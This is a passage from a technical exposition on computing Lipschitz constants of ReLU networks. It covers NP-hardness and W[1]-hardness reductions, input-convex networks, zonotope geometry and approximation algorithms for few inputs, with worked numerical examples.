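On trained networks, the l-infinity semidefinite program gave tighter bounds than its guarantee. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and computed the constants for the score of one digit. With 16 hidden neurons, they tried all 65,536 activation patterns and found a relaxed constant of 175.24. The program returned 185.18, under 6 percent more, while the product of the layer norms was 578.54. The largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs was also 175.24. The true constant is at least as large as the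 gradient norm at any actual input, so on this network it agrees with the relaxed constant to two decimals. With 256 hidden neurons, there are too many patterns to try. The program returned 425.04 and the largest gradient norm at random inputs was 306.98, so the true constant lies between these values and the program overestimates it by a factor of at most 1.39.

These guarantees cover only the relaxed constant, which can be far above the true one. Consider a staircase with one input and an even number n of neurons:

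f(x) = R(x) − R(x − 1) + R(x − 2) − R(x − 3) + … − R(x − n + 1).

As x increases, the neurons become active one after another, and the slope alternates between 1 and 0. The true constant is 1, but the relaxed constant is n/2, because the formula also allows us to activate only the neurons with positive output weights. With 100 neurons, any upper bound on the relaxed constant is at least 50 times the true constant, however good the approximation algorithm is. The example needs both biases and negative output weights, which ordinary networks have.

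### When some patterns are unreachable

The l1 constant is also hard if we don't assume that every pattern is reachable. The closed form still takes one pass through the weights, but it can give the wrong value, as it does on the staircase, where it returns n/2. The true value is the largest gradient among the reachable patterns, and there may be exponentially many of these patterns.

Froese and colleagues prove that computing the lp constant exactly is NP-hard for every p in (0, ∞], using a reduction from the problem of finding a group of mutually connected vertices in a graph. This extends Scaman and Virmaux's theorem from p = 2 to all these values of p. For p below 1, the lp formula violates the triangle inequality and so doesn't define a norm, but Froese and colleagues show that the constant equals the l1 constant, which is the largest absolute entry of any gradient.

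The theorem covers only exact computation. In the proof, the constant is at least 8T² if the group of vertices exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it doesn't, where T grows with the size of the group. The ratio between these bounds approaches 1 as T grows, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that comes within, say, 10 percent of the l1 constant. With two hidden layers, even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

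### Input-convex networks

The l1 constant becomes easy to compute again if we restrict the signs of the weights. In an input-convex network, the first-layer weights can have any sign but all later weights are nonnegative, so the network computes a convex function. Such networks have applications in optimal control, optimal transport and convex optimization. With one hidden layer, only the output weights must be nonnegative, and the true and relaxed constants then agree. Froese and colleagues show that for input-convex networks of any depth, computing the l1 constant takes polynomial time, and computing the l-infinity constant takes 2ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs.

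When the network has no biases, we can derive both results in a few lines. A convex function made of linear pieces equals the largest of its pieces at every point, so f(x) is the largest value of a·x over all the gradients a of the network. The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of these gradients, that is, the largest value of a·x over all gradients a and all inputs x of size at most 1. We can do the two maximizations in either order. If we maximize over the gradients first, we get

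L = the largest value of f(x) over all x with ‖x‖ at most 1.

A convex function on a ball with corners attains its maximum at a corner. The corners of the l1 ball are the points eᵢ and −eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. So the l1 constant is the largest of the 2d numbers f(e₁), f(−e₁), …, f(e_d), f(−e_d), and running the network 2d times gives it exactly. The corners of the l-infinity ball are the 2ᵈ points with every coordinate equal to 1 or −1. Checking them all takes 1,024 runs with 10 inputs and is infeasible with 784. The l2 ball has no corners, so this argument gives no finite list of points to check.

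The three-neuron network with a plus sign in front of the last neuron is f = R(x1 + x2) + R(x1 − x2) + R(x1). At the corners of the l1 ball, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), its values are 3, 0, 1 and 1, so the l1 constant is 3. At the corners of the l-infinity ball, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), its values are 3, 3, 0 and 0, so the l-infinity constant is also 3.

Froese and colleagues reach the result by solving one linear program for each corner. The optimal value of each program is the value of f at that corner, so for a network without biases we can evaluate f directly instead. Biases don't change the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network, so we can set them to 0 first. They can shift the boundaries between linear regions and create new regions, but the gradients with the largest norm still occur far from the origin.

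The method can fail if an output weight is negative. The network R(x1 − x2) − R(x1 − 2·x2) has the values 0, 0, 0 and −1 at the four corners of the l1 ball, which would suggest a constant of 1. But at (−1, −0.75) only the second neuron is active and the gradient is (−1, 2), and the l1 constant is 2.

### The longest vector in a zonotope

For one hidden layer, finding the largest gradient means finding the longest vector, measured in the dual norm, in the zonotope generated by w₁, …, wₙ. This zonotope is the set of all sums λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ with each λᵢ between 0 and 1, and the relaxed constant is the length of its longest vector. A norm is convex, so it attains its maximum over the zonotope at a vertex, where every λᵢ can be 0 or 1. This is the longest-vector-sum problem that Shenmaier studied.

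*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) describes how, if the output weights are positive and there are no biases, each linear region corresponds to one vertex of the zonotope, and that vertex is the gradient on the region. In the three-neuron network with the plus sign, the generators are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), and the zonotope is a hexagon with vertices (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1), one for each of the six sectors. The two unreachable patterns give (2, 0) and (1, 0), which lie inside the hexagon and so can't be the longest vector in any norm. This is another way to see why the true and relaxed constants agree for such networks.

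With the minus sign, the third generator is (−1, 0), and the hexagon shifts one unit to the left. The vertex (3, 0) moves to (2, 0). This is the longest vector in the new hexagon, but it now comes from the unreachable pattern 1,1,0.

Researchers had settled many cases of the zonotope problem before anyone connected it to networks. Translating between the two problems replaces the norm with its dual, so the longest vector in l-infinity gives the l1 constant, and the longest in l1 gives the l-infinity constant. A. E. Baburin and A. V. Pyatkin showed in 2007 that finding the longest vector takes polynomial time in l-infinity and is tractable in l1 when the dimension is small. According to Froese and colleagues, Shenmaier proved that the problem is NP-hard, and hard to approximate, for every lp norm with finite p ≥ 1. For networks with positive output weights, l1 is therefore the only easy input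 norm among the lp norms with p ≥ 1.

### Networks with several outputs

The Lipschitz constant of a network with several outputs depends on a norm for the output as well as one for the input. Jordan and Dimakis define the constant for any pair of norms and show that it equals the largest induced norm of the network's Jacobians, its matrices of partial derivatives. The induced norm of a matrix M is the largest output norm of Mv over all v with input norm at most 1.

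For some pairs of norms, computing the Lipschitz constant is hard even if the network has no ReLU. The Lipschitz constant of the linear map f(x) = Mx is the induced norm of M, and the following table shows how hard this norm is to compute.

| Input norm | l1 output | l2 output | l-infinity output |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | easy | easy | easy |
| l2 | NP-hard | easy | easy |
| l-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy |

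If the input norm is l1, the best step changes a single input, so the induced norm is the largest column of M, measured in the output norm. If the output norm is l-infinity, only one output matters, and the induced norm is the largest row of M, measured in the dual of the input norm. From l2 to l2, it is the spectral norm. Alon and Naor proved hardness from l-infinity to l1, and Briët, Regev and Saket proved it from l-infinity to l2. Hardness from l2 to l1 follows because the norm of M from l-infinity to l2 equals the norm of its transpose from l2 to l1.

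The l1 column also follows from the results for networks with one output. The l1 norm of Mx is the sum of |mᵢ·x| over the rows mᵢ of M, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value. The induced norm of M from any input norm to l1 is therefore the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network with one hidden layer and one output, so computing the norm is as hard as computing that constant.

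A classifier often doesn't need an output norm. Wang and colleagues point out that one can certify a prediction using the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores, which is a single output. This requires one constant for each pair of classes, but only an input norm has to be chosen.

The table below compares the input norms for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

| Input norm | Exact constant, positive output weights | Best fast guarantee for the relaxed constant | Exact true constant, any weights |
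|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | one pass through the weights | exact | NP-hard |
| lp, 1 < p < 2 | NP-hard | no constant factor | NP-hard |
| l2 | NP-hard | factor 1.253 | NP-hard |
| lp, 2 < p < ∞ | NP-hard | constant factor | NP-hard |
| l-infinity | NP-hard, but 2ᵈ evaluations suffice for d inputs | factor 1.783 | NP-hard |

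## Why even rough approximation is NP-hard with two hidden layers

With one hidden layer, the l2 and l-infinity constants are hard to compute, but fast algorithms still get within a fixed factor of the relaxed constant. No guarantee of this kind holds with two hidden layers. Jordan and Dimakis proved the first hardness result for approximation in this setting in 2020, for the l1 and l-infinity constants. Assuming a standard conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor of order d¹⁻ᶜ for a network with d inputs and any c > 0. For a sense of scale, d¹⁻ᶜ is about 500 when d = 1,000 and c = 0.1, though the theorem only describes growth as d increases.

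### From independent sets to gradients

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two. Finding the largest one is among the hardest problems to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis turn a graph with n vertices into a network with n inputs whose l-infinity constant is the size of the largest independent set. An input near 1 means its vertex is in the set, and an input near −1 means it is not.

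The first hidden layer clamps the inputs. It has two neurons per vertex, which together compute

ψ(t) = R(t + 1) − R(t − 1) − 1.

This function equals t between −1 and 1, and it stays at −1 below that range and at 1 above it.

The second hidden layer has one neuron per vertex. If vertex i has kᵢ neighbours, its neuron receives

Iᵢ = ψ(xᵢ) − (the sum of ψ(xⱼ) over the neighbours j of i) − (kᵢ + 1 − ε),

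where ε is a small positive number; Jordan and Dimakis take 1/(n + 2). The first two parts of Iᵢ contain kᵢ + 1 terms, and none of these terms can exceed 1. For Iᵢ to be positive, every one of them must therefore be above 1 − ε. So neuron i is active only if xᵢ is above 1 − ε and the inputs of all its neighbours are below −1 + ε. Two neighbouring vertices can't both have active neurons, since each would need the other's input to be near −1 and its own to be near 1. The active neurons of the second layer always form an independent set.

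The output layer sums the terms R(Iᵢ)/(kᵢ + 1). When all inputs lie strictly between −1 and 1, each active neuron i adds a vector to the gradient with 1/(kᵢ + 1) at its own input and −1/(kᵢ + 1) at each neighbour's input. This vector has l1 norm 1. The vectors of different active neurons never cancel, because a vertex in the set receives only its own positive entry (its neighbours' neurons are off) and a vertex outside the set receives only negative entries. So the l1 norm of the gradient is the number of active neurons. Clamping an input replaces its entry by 0, which cannot increase the norm.

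We still need, for every independent set, a point that activates the neurons of its members. We set the members' inputs to 1 − ε/(2n) and all other inputs to −1 + ε/(2n). For each member, the kᵢ + 1 terms then add up to at least kᵢ + 1 − ε/2, which is enough to activate its neuron. The l-infinity constant, which is the largest l1 norm of any gradient, therefore equals the size of the largest independent set.

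### A path of three vertices

Take vertices 1, 2 and 3 with edges 1–2 and 2–3. The largest independent set is {1, 3}. With ε = 0.2 and uᵢ = ψ(xᵢ), the network is

h = R(u₁ − u₂ − 1.8)/2 + R(u₂ − u₁ − u₃ − 2.8)/3 + R(u₃ − u₂ − 1.8)/2.

| Inputs | Active second-layer neurons | Gradient | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, −0.95, 0.95) | 1 and 3 | (1/2, −1, 1/2) | 2 |
| (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95) | 2 | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 |
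| (0.95, −0.95, −0.95) | 1 | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 can't be active together. That would require u₁ − u₂ > 1.8 and u₂ − u₁ − u₃ > 2.8, and adding these inequalities gives −u₃ > 4.6, which is impossible because the first hidden layer keeps u₃ at or above −1. Without this clamp, the inputs (2, 0, −5) would satisfy both inequalities, since 2 − 0 > 1.8 and 0 − 2 + 5 > 2.8.

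The region with the steepest gradient is small even here. In the cube where every input lies between −1 and 1, only one point in 3,000 activates both neurons 1 and 3, so computing gradients at 1,000 random points would most likely give an estimate of 1 instead of the true constant of 2.

For the l1 constant, we need one large gradient entry instead of a large sum. Jordan and Dimakis add another clamped input z, which every second-layer neuron receives with weight kᵢ + 1. They also double the thresholds to 2(kᵢ + 1 − ε) and the divisors to 2(kᵢ + 1). Each active neuron then adds 1/2 to the gradient entry for z, and no other entry grows as fast. On the path, activating neurons 1 and 3 gives the gradient (1/4, −1/2, 1/4, 1), so the l1 constant is 1. In general it is half the size of the largest independent set. Jordan and Dimakis give the entry for z as the size of the set, omitting the factor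 of 1/2, but this does not affect ratios.

### The assumption and the meaning of d

Jordan and Dimakis assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in sub-exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of conditions of the form "this or that or the other" on true-or-false variables. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, 3-SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

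The weaker assumption, P ≠ NP, is enough for the theorem because the network can be built in polynomial time and approximating the largest independent set is already NP-hard. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that this holds for a ratio of n¹⁻ᶜ for every c > 0. Froese and colleagues accordingly describe the result of Jordan and Dimakis as NP-hardness.

In the theorem, d is the number of inputs, but the surrounding text calls it the encoding size of the network, which also grows with the number of weights. The proof supports the result in terms of the number of inputs, which is also how a NeurIPS reviewer read it.

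The reduction gives a much weaker result in terms of encoding size. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, let N = n + m, which is proportional to the number of weights. A greedy method that repeatedly picks a vertex with the fewest neighbours, then deletes it and those neighbours, always finds an independent set with at least n²/(2m + n) vertices. No independent set has more than n vertices, so the ratio is at most (2m + n)/n, which is below 2N/n. The ratio is also at most n, and the smaller of n and 2N/n never exceeds √(2N). A fast algorithm can therefore achieve a ratio of √(2N) on these networks, far below N¹⁻ᶜ for small c. The claim about encoding size is still true, but proving it takes a different argument.

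### Positivity and one more ReLU

For ReLU networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any ratio is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network φ with one hidden layer is positive for some input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is NP-complete even for networks without biases.

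They reduce from a problem called Positive Cut. The edges of a graph carry whole-number weights, some of them negative, and we ask whether some split of the vertices into two groups makes the total weight of the edges between the groups positive. The network has one input per vertex and two neurons per edge:

φ(x) = the sum of wᵢⱼ (R(xᵢ − xⱼ) + R(xⱼ − xᵢ)) over all edges ij.

The two neurons for an edge add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If we set the inputs to 1 for one group of vertices and 0 for the other, φ is the weight of the cut between them, so a cut with positive weight gives a positive output.

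For the other direction, take any input x and slide a threshold from its smallest entry to its largest. Each position of the threshold cuts the vertices into those with entries above it and those with entries below it, and vertices i and j are on opposite sides for a length of |xᵢ − xⱼ|. So φ(x) is the length of each gap between consecutive sorted entries of x times the weight of the cut there, summed over all gaps. If no cut has positive weight, φ(x) can't be positive either.

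Now pass the output through one more ReLU:

g(x) = R(φ(x)).

This network has two hidden layers, the second with a single neuron. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. If φ is never positive, g is 0 everywhere and L = 0. If φ is positive at some x, then g(x) > 0 while g(0) = 0, so L > 0. An approximation of L within a factor k is 0 exactly when L is 0, so checking whether it is 0 would solve Positive Cut. This holds for every k, including factors that grow with the size of the network, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor.

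The choice of norm doesn't matter here, because whether a function is constant doesn't depend on how we measure distance. Froese and colleagues state the result for every p in (0, ∞], including l2, which the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis doesn't cover. The problem also stays hard for deeper networks, since applying R again to a nonnegative number leaves it unchanged.

A triangle shows how much the last ReLU does. Let the weight of edge 1–2 be w and give the other two edges weight −2:

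φ(x) = w|x₁ − x₂| − 2|x₁ − x₃| − 2|x₂ − x₃|.

For w = 2, the cuts that isolate vertex 1 and vertex 2 each have weight 2 − 2 = 0, and the cut that isolates vertex 3 has weight −4, so no cut has positive weight. It also follows directly from the triangle inequality that φ is never positive. For w = 3, the cut that isolates vertex 1 has weight 1, and φ(1, 0, 0) = 1.

| Input norm | φ, w = 2 | φ, w = 3 | g, w = 2 | g, w = 3 |
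|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| l2 | 5.66 | 6.48 | 0 | 6.48 |
| l-infinity | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Changing one weight from 2 to 3 raises the Lipschitz constants of φ by at most a quarter, but after the last ReLU the same change raises the constant from 0 to its full value.

The question can also be stated geometrically. The neurons of φ with positive output weights generate one zonotope, as in the previous section, and those with negative output weights generate another. The first zonotope is not contained in the second exactly when φ is positive somewhere. In the triangle, the second zonotope is a parallelogram with a corner at (2, −2, 0), and the first is a line segment from (−w, w, 0) to (w, −w, 0). For w = 2 the segment ends exactly at the corner, and for w = 3 it extends outside the parallelogram. Adrian Kulmburg and Matthias Althoff had already proved in 2021 that testing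 whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella acknowledge that this result implies theirs, but they consider their own reduction more direct.

As with the Max-Cut network, restricting the inputs to a region doesn't make the problem easier. For any fixed region that contains a ball around some point z, we can choose the biases so that the network computes φ(x − z). If φ is positive anywhere, scaling its input down gives a positive output inside the ball. So the local constant over the region is positive exactly when a positive cut exists.

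### Why the trick fails with one hidden layer

The same argument for one hidden layer would need a family of networks for which it is hard to tell whether the function is constant. No such family exists unless P = NP. Each neuron of a one-hidden-layer network switches on or off at a hyperplane that extends across the whole input space, and the gradient changes by the same vector wherever we cross it. If several neurons share a hyperplane, we add their changes together. The function is constant exactly when the gradient is zero in one region and all these changes are zero, and a single pass through the weights can check both. Froese, Grillo and Skutella use the same idea to find an input at which a nonzero network has a nonzero output. If the gradient is zero in one region, they step into a neighbouring one.

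The jumps give a rough approximation of the true constant for any input norm and any signs of the output weights. Let G be the dual norm of the gradient in one region, J the largest dual norm of any jump, and m the number of surfaces.

- The true constant is at least G. It is also at least J/2, because the gradients on the two sides of a surface differ by the jump, and two vectors that are both shorter than J/2 can't differ by a vector of length J.
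- The true constant is at most G + mJ, because a straight line from one region to another crosses each surface at most once.

If M is the larger of G and J/2, the Lipschitz constant lies between M and (2m + 1)M. This guarantee is poor because the factor 2m + 1 grows with the network. But any method that guarantees a finite factor must be able to recognize when a network computes a constant function, which is already NP-hard with two hidden layers.

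The argument fails with a second layer because we can't read off the weights where its neurons switch between active and inactive. A second-layer neuron switches where the first layer's combined output crosses zero, and it may never cross zero. Deciding whether a given neuron is ever active is exactly the positivity question.

### How much the results exclude

The positivity argument compares a constant of exactly 0 with a positive one, so an algorithm that returned 0.001 instead of 0 would fail the test despite being accurate enough for most purposes. The problem stays hard when the constant is never 0. To show this, we multiply R(φ) by a large number M and add a new input x₀ to the output, carrying it through the hidden layers as R(x₀) − R(−x₀). If φ is never positive, the l-infinity constant of the new network is 1. If φ is positive somewhere, some cut has weight at least 1, because the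 weights are whole numbers, and the constant is at least M + 1. With M = 1,000, an algorithm that was always within 100 of the true value could tell the two cases apart, so approximation within a fixed additive error is NP-hard too.

This version needs a weight as large as M, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose error may grow in proportion to the size of the weights. The independent-set networks are more informative because their weights can be small. If we divide by kᵢ + 1 in the second layer instead of the output layer, the network computes the same function, every weight lies between −1 and 1, and the product of the layer norms for l-infinity is 2n for every graph. The true constant can be anything from 1 to n. By Zuckerman's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose constant is at least n¹⁻ᶜ from those whose constant is at most nᶜ. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm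 can reliably tell whether the product bound is nearly right or too large by a factor of almost n, even for networks with small weights and a constant of at least 1.

Sound upper bounds such as the product of the layer norms are still available, but the theorems imply that every fast method for computing them must be very loose on some networks. For the triangle with w = 2, the true l-infinity constant of g is 0, but the relaxed constant is 8 and the product of the layer norms is 24. For the independent-set network of a complete graph on n vertices, the true constant is 1, because an independent set can contain only one vertex. The pattern with every second-layer neuron active is unreachable, but its gradient has l1 norm n − 2. With 100 vertices, the relaxed constant is therefore at least 98, and the product is 200. Ignoring which patterns are reachable makes this kind of error unavoidable,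 but accounting for reachability fully would require solving the independent-set problem.

The same limit applies to fast lower bounds. A method that returned a positive lower bound whenever the Lipschitz constant was positive could be used to decide whether the constant is positive, which is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, every fast method for lower bounds must return 0 on some networks whose Lipschitz constant is positive.

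Both families encode graphs, as the Max-Cut network does, so it remains open here too whether the problem is hard for trained networks. Jordan and Dimakis justify an exact method with no polynomial-time guarantee by noting that solvers for mixed-integer programs usually finish much faster than their worst case. Restricting the weights can also remove the difficulty. Both reductions rely on negative weights after the first layer. The independent-set network subtracts the neighbours' inputs, and Positive Cut is trivial unless some edges have negative weight. Input-convex networks exclude negative weights after the first layer, which is why their l1 constant can stay easy to compute at any depth. Both families also need at least one input per vertex, so the proofs don't apply to networks with only a few inputs.

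## Hardness with few inputs

The hard networks of the previous sections need at least one input for every vertex of a graph, so their hardness might come entirely from the large number of inputs. Many networks have only a few inputs, such as a controller that takes five sensor readings. Researchers also often assume that high-dimensional data such as images lie near a surface of much lower dimension. With few inputs, it becomes practical to list all the linear regions and take the largest gradient norm.

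### Listing the regions

With one hidden layer, the regions are the pieces into which n flat surfaces, one per neuron, cut the input space. Suppose that some surfaces are already in place and we add another. It splits every region it passes through, so the number of new regions equals the number of pieces into which the old surfaces cut the new one. Counting those pieces is the same problem in one dimension fewer. Working this through gives at most

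1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions for n neurons and d inputs, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n.

| Inputs | Regions, 20 neurons | Regions, 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 101 |
| 2 | 211 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 79,375,496 |
| 10 | 616,666 | about 19 trillion |

With two inputs, at most 211 of the roughly one million possible activation patterns of 20 neurons have a region. Without biases, all the surfaces pass through the origin and the limit drops to 2·(1 + (n − 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)). For 20 neurons, that is 40 regions with two inputs and 524,288 with ten. For three neurons and two inputs, the limit is 6, the number of sectors in the three-neuron example.

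Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists the regions of deeper networks one layer at a time. For each region, it stores the defining inequalities and the affine function that the network computes there up to the current layer. Inside a region, each neuron of the next layer receives an affine function of the input, so it again switches along a flat surface. These surfaces cut the region into at most as many pieces as the table lists, and a linear program checks whether each piece has an interior. After the last hidden layer, the stored functions give the network's gradient on every region, and the largest dual norm of these gradients is the Lipschitz constant.

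The region counts multiply from layer to layer. Two hidden layers of 20 neurons each have at most 211² = 44,521 regions with two inputs and about 380 billion with ten. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the running time is n^(h·d) times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write the network down.

### Fixed-parameter tractability and W[1]-hardness

For a fixed depth and number of inputs, this running time is polynomial, but the degree of the polynomial depends on both. With one hidden layer and ten inputs, doubling the width multiplies the running time by roughly a thousand. It would be better to have a running time of the form g(d)·Nᶜ, where d is the number of inputs, N is the size of the network, and c is the same for every d. Even if g grows very fast, doubling N would then multiply the running time by the same factor for 2 inputs as for 20. A problem with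 such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable, with d as the parameter. Computing the l-infinity constant of input-convex networks is an example, since the running time is 2ᵈ times a polynomial.

Complexity theorists use W[1]-hardness, a counterpart of NP-hardness, to argue that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. The class W[1] includes the problem of finding a clique, a set of k mutually connected vertices, in a graph with n vertices. Trying every group of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody has found a method that takes g(k)·nᶜ steps. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in W[1], which most researchers consider impossible.

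A proof of W[1]-hardness can encode the search for a clique of size k as a network, but the number of inputs may then depend only on k, not on the size of the graph. The Max-Cut and independent-set networks do not meet this condition.

### From a clique to a network

Froese and colleagues meet the condition with a network that has one input for each member of the clique. They start from the problem of finding a clique with exactly one vertex of each colour in a graph whose vertices are each given one of k colours. The value of input c determines which vertex of colour c to pick.

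Each vertex gets a whole number as its label. The labels form a Sidon set, in which different pairs have different sums, so the sum of two labels identifies the pair of vertices. The greedy construction gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on, and the m-th number is at most of order m³, so the labels stay small.

The hidden layer produces two kinds of spikes, each made of three neurons.

- A node spike rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as input c passes the label of a vertex of colour c. It is positive only within 1/8 of the label, and its slope is 8 on the way up and −8 on the way down. For the label w, the formula is R(8(x − w) + 1) − R(16(x − w)) + R(8(x − w) − 1).
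- An edge spike does the same for the sum of two inputs. For an edge between vertices with labels v and w, it is positive when the sum is within 1/4 of v + w, and its slope is 4 or −4 in each of the two inputs.

The output f is the sum of all the spikes. At any input, at most one node spike per colour and one edge spike per pair of colours can be positive, so f never exceeds T = k + k(k − 1)/2. If the graph contains the required clique, setting the inputs to the labels of its vertices gives T. If f exceeds T − 1 at some input, every colour and every pair of colours must contribute a positive spike. Each input is then within 1/8 of a label, and each sum of two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of their labels. The positive edge spike there means that the two vertices are connected. So the maximum of f is T if the clique exists and at most T − 1 if it doesn't.

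In a small example, three colours have two vertices each, labelled 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. If the edges are 1–4, 1–13 and 4–13, the input (1, 4, 13) gives three node spikes and three edge spikes, so f = 6 = T. If we replace the edge 4–13 by 4–21, whose labels sum to 25, the same input gives only 5, because no edge now has the sum 4 + 13 = 17. Both networks have three inputs and 27 neurons.

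The network's height now encodes the clique, but the Lipschitz constant measures steepness. Froese and colleagues add one more input y that moves all the others together:

h(x, y) = f(x₁ + Ty, …, xₖ + Ty).

Suppose the clique exists, and set each input 1/16 below the label of its vertex. Every relevant spike is then rising. When y increases, a node spike rises with slope 8T. An edge spike has slope 4 in each of its two inputs, so it also rises with slope 8T. The T spikes together give the gradient an entry of 8T² for y.

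If there is no clique, then in every region at least one colour or pair of colours contributes nothing. Each of the other spikes adds a vector whose dual norm is at most 8(T + 1), so the gradient norm is at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8. For three colours, the constant is at least 288 with a clique and at most 280 without one. The factor T in front of y ensures this gap, because a missing spike lowers the entry for y by 8T, while the remaining T − 1 spikes can add at most 8 each through the other inputs. Changing y alone by 1 is a change of size 1 in every lp norm, so the proof covers all of them.

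The network has d = k + 1 inputs, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would yield one for cliques. Computing the constant is therefore W[1]-hard in d, even with a single hidden layer. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of n in any algorithm for cliques must grow in proportion to k. The reduction then implies that no algorithm for the Lipschitz constant can run in time g(d)·N to a power that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. Enumerating the regions is essentially optimal in this sense.

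The word "essentially" leaves open whether an exponent of c·d with c below 1 is possible, a question Froese and colleagues raise. For 100 neurons and ten inputs, halving the exponent would reduce 100¹⁰ to 100⁵, or ten billion, so a positive answer could matter in practice. Restricting the weights to be small or sparse doesn't help, because each neuron in the network above already depends on at most three inputs and the weights are polynomially bounded.

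With a second hidden layer, even rough approximation is W[1]-hard, because the positivity argument of the previous section applies to the network R(f − T + 1). Froese and colleagues prove that exact computation with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard, where W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on are classes that researchers believe contain progressively harder problems. In their networks for two or more layers, each of the k inputs holds the index of a variable to set to true. One layer decodes these indices, and the later layers evaluate a logical formula, with about one layer for each alternation between "and" and "or".

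### Networks with positive output weights

The spikes need negative output weights, because a sum of ReLU neurons with positive weights can't come back down after rising. The clique reduction therefore doesn't apply to input-convex networks. For these networks, fast algorithms already existed for the l1 and l-infinity constants when there are few inputs, but no one knew whether the constants for l2 and the other lp norms in between could also be computed quickly. In 2025 researchers posed this as an open problem at COLT, a conference on learning theory.

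Three papers independently settled the question in August 2026. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that computing the l2 constant of such networks is W[1]-hard. Das and colleagues proved the same of the lp constant for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, as did Cao, Qi and Wang (2026) in *lp-norm maximization over zonotopes is W[1]-hard*. Das and colleagues report that an AI pipeline had also produced a proof for l2.

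All these proofs use the zonotope of the previous sections and face the same problem. We can include or omit each generator of a zonotope freely, but a reduction must force us to pick exactly one vertex for each colour. The proofs solve this by placing points on a circle. Take a regular hexagon with its corners on the unit circle, start at the corner (1, 0), and use three consecutive edges as generators. Of the eight ways to include or omit them, six end at the six corners and two end at the centre. The corners are the longest vectors, so maximizing the length forces a choice of one corner. A polygon with 2m corners offers m choices (opposite corners count as the same choice) and uses only two coordinates, however large m is. With k polygons in separate pairs of coordinates, we can make k choices with 2k coordinates.

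The choices must also agree with each other. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana start from the problem of finding a small pattern graph inside a large graph, where each pattern vertex may be mapped only to a given group of vertices. One polygon for each pattern vertex selects a vertex of the large graph, and one polygon for each pattern edge selects an edge. Every corner also has labels in additional coordinates. Each vertex's label is a unit vector in its own direction. If a selected edge ends at the selected vertex, both contribute the same unit vector, and the sum has length 2. If it ends elsewhere, the two vectors point in different directions and the sum is shorter. The total length is therefore largest when all the choices agree. For patterns in which each of the k vertices has three edges, the construction uses 11k + 1 inputs, and every neuron depends on at most nine of them.

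This reduction excludes only exponents that grow more slowly than d/log d, which leaves a small gap. Das and colleagues need 2k inputs for l2, and Cao, Qi and Wang need 2k + 1. Both groups reduce from coloured cliques and conclude that the exponent must grow in proportion to d. For l2, enumeration is therefore essentially optimal even when the network is convex.

### Approximation with few inputs

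Positive output weights do make approximation easy when there are few inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana give a short proof for l2 that we can restate in terms of gradients. For a network without biases, f(x) is the largest z·x over the zonotope, as before, and the gradient at x attains this maximum. Let z* be the longest gradient, with length L, and let u be a unit vector at an angle θ from z*. The gradient z at u satisfies

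‖z‖ ≥ z·u ≥ z*·u = L·cos θ.

So any direction close to the best one gives a gradient that is almost as long, even if that direction lies in a different region. To approximate L within a factor 1 + ε, we spread enough directions over the sphere that every possible z* is within an angle of arccos(1/(1 + ε)) of one of them. We then compute the gradient for each direction and keep the longest.

With two inputs and an accuracy of 1 percent, the angle is about 8 degrees, and 23 evenly spaced directions are enough for any number of neurons. With ten inputs, a cap of 8 degrees covers such a small part of the sphere that we need at least 360 million directions. For 20 neurons and ten inputs, listing the 524,288 regions takes less computation than checking that many directions. For 100 neurons, there can be nearly 4 trillion regions, so checking the directions is better.

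Other algorithms work for any norm. Vladimir Shenmaier's random sampling algorithm, published in 2018, takes on the order of (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ steps, times a polynomial. Froese and colleagues make the hidden layer narrower. They use a known randomized method to replace the zonotope's n generators with about d·log d/ε² new ones, so that each zonotope fits inside a copy of the other enlarged by a factor of 1 + ε. Enumerating the corners of the new zonotope then gives the constant to within a factor of 1 + ε. Froese and colleagues note that this has a higher worst-case running time than Shenmaier's algorithm but may be faster in practice.

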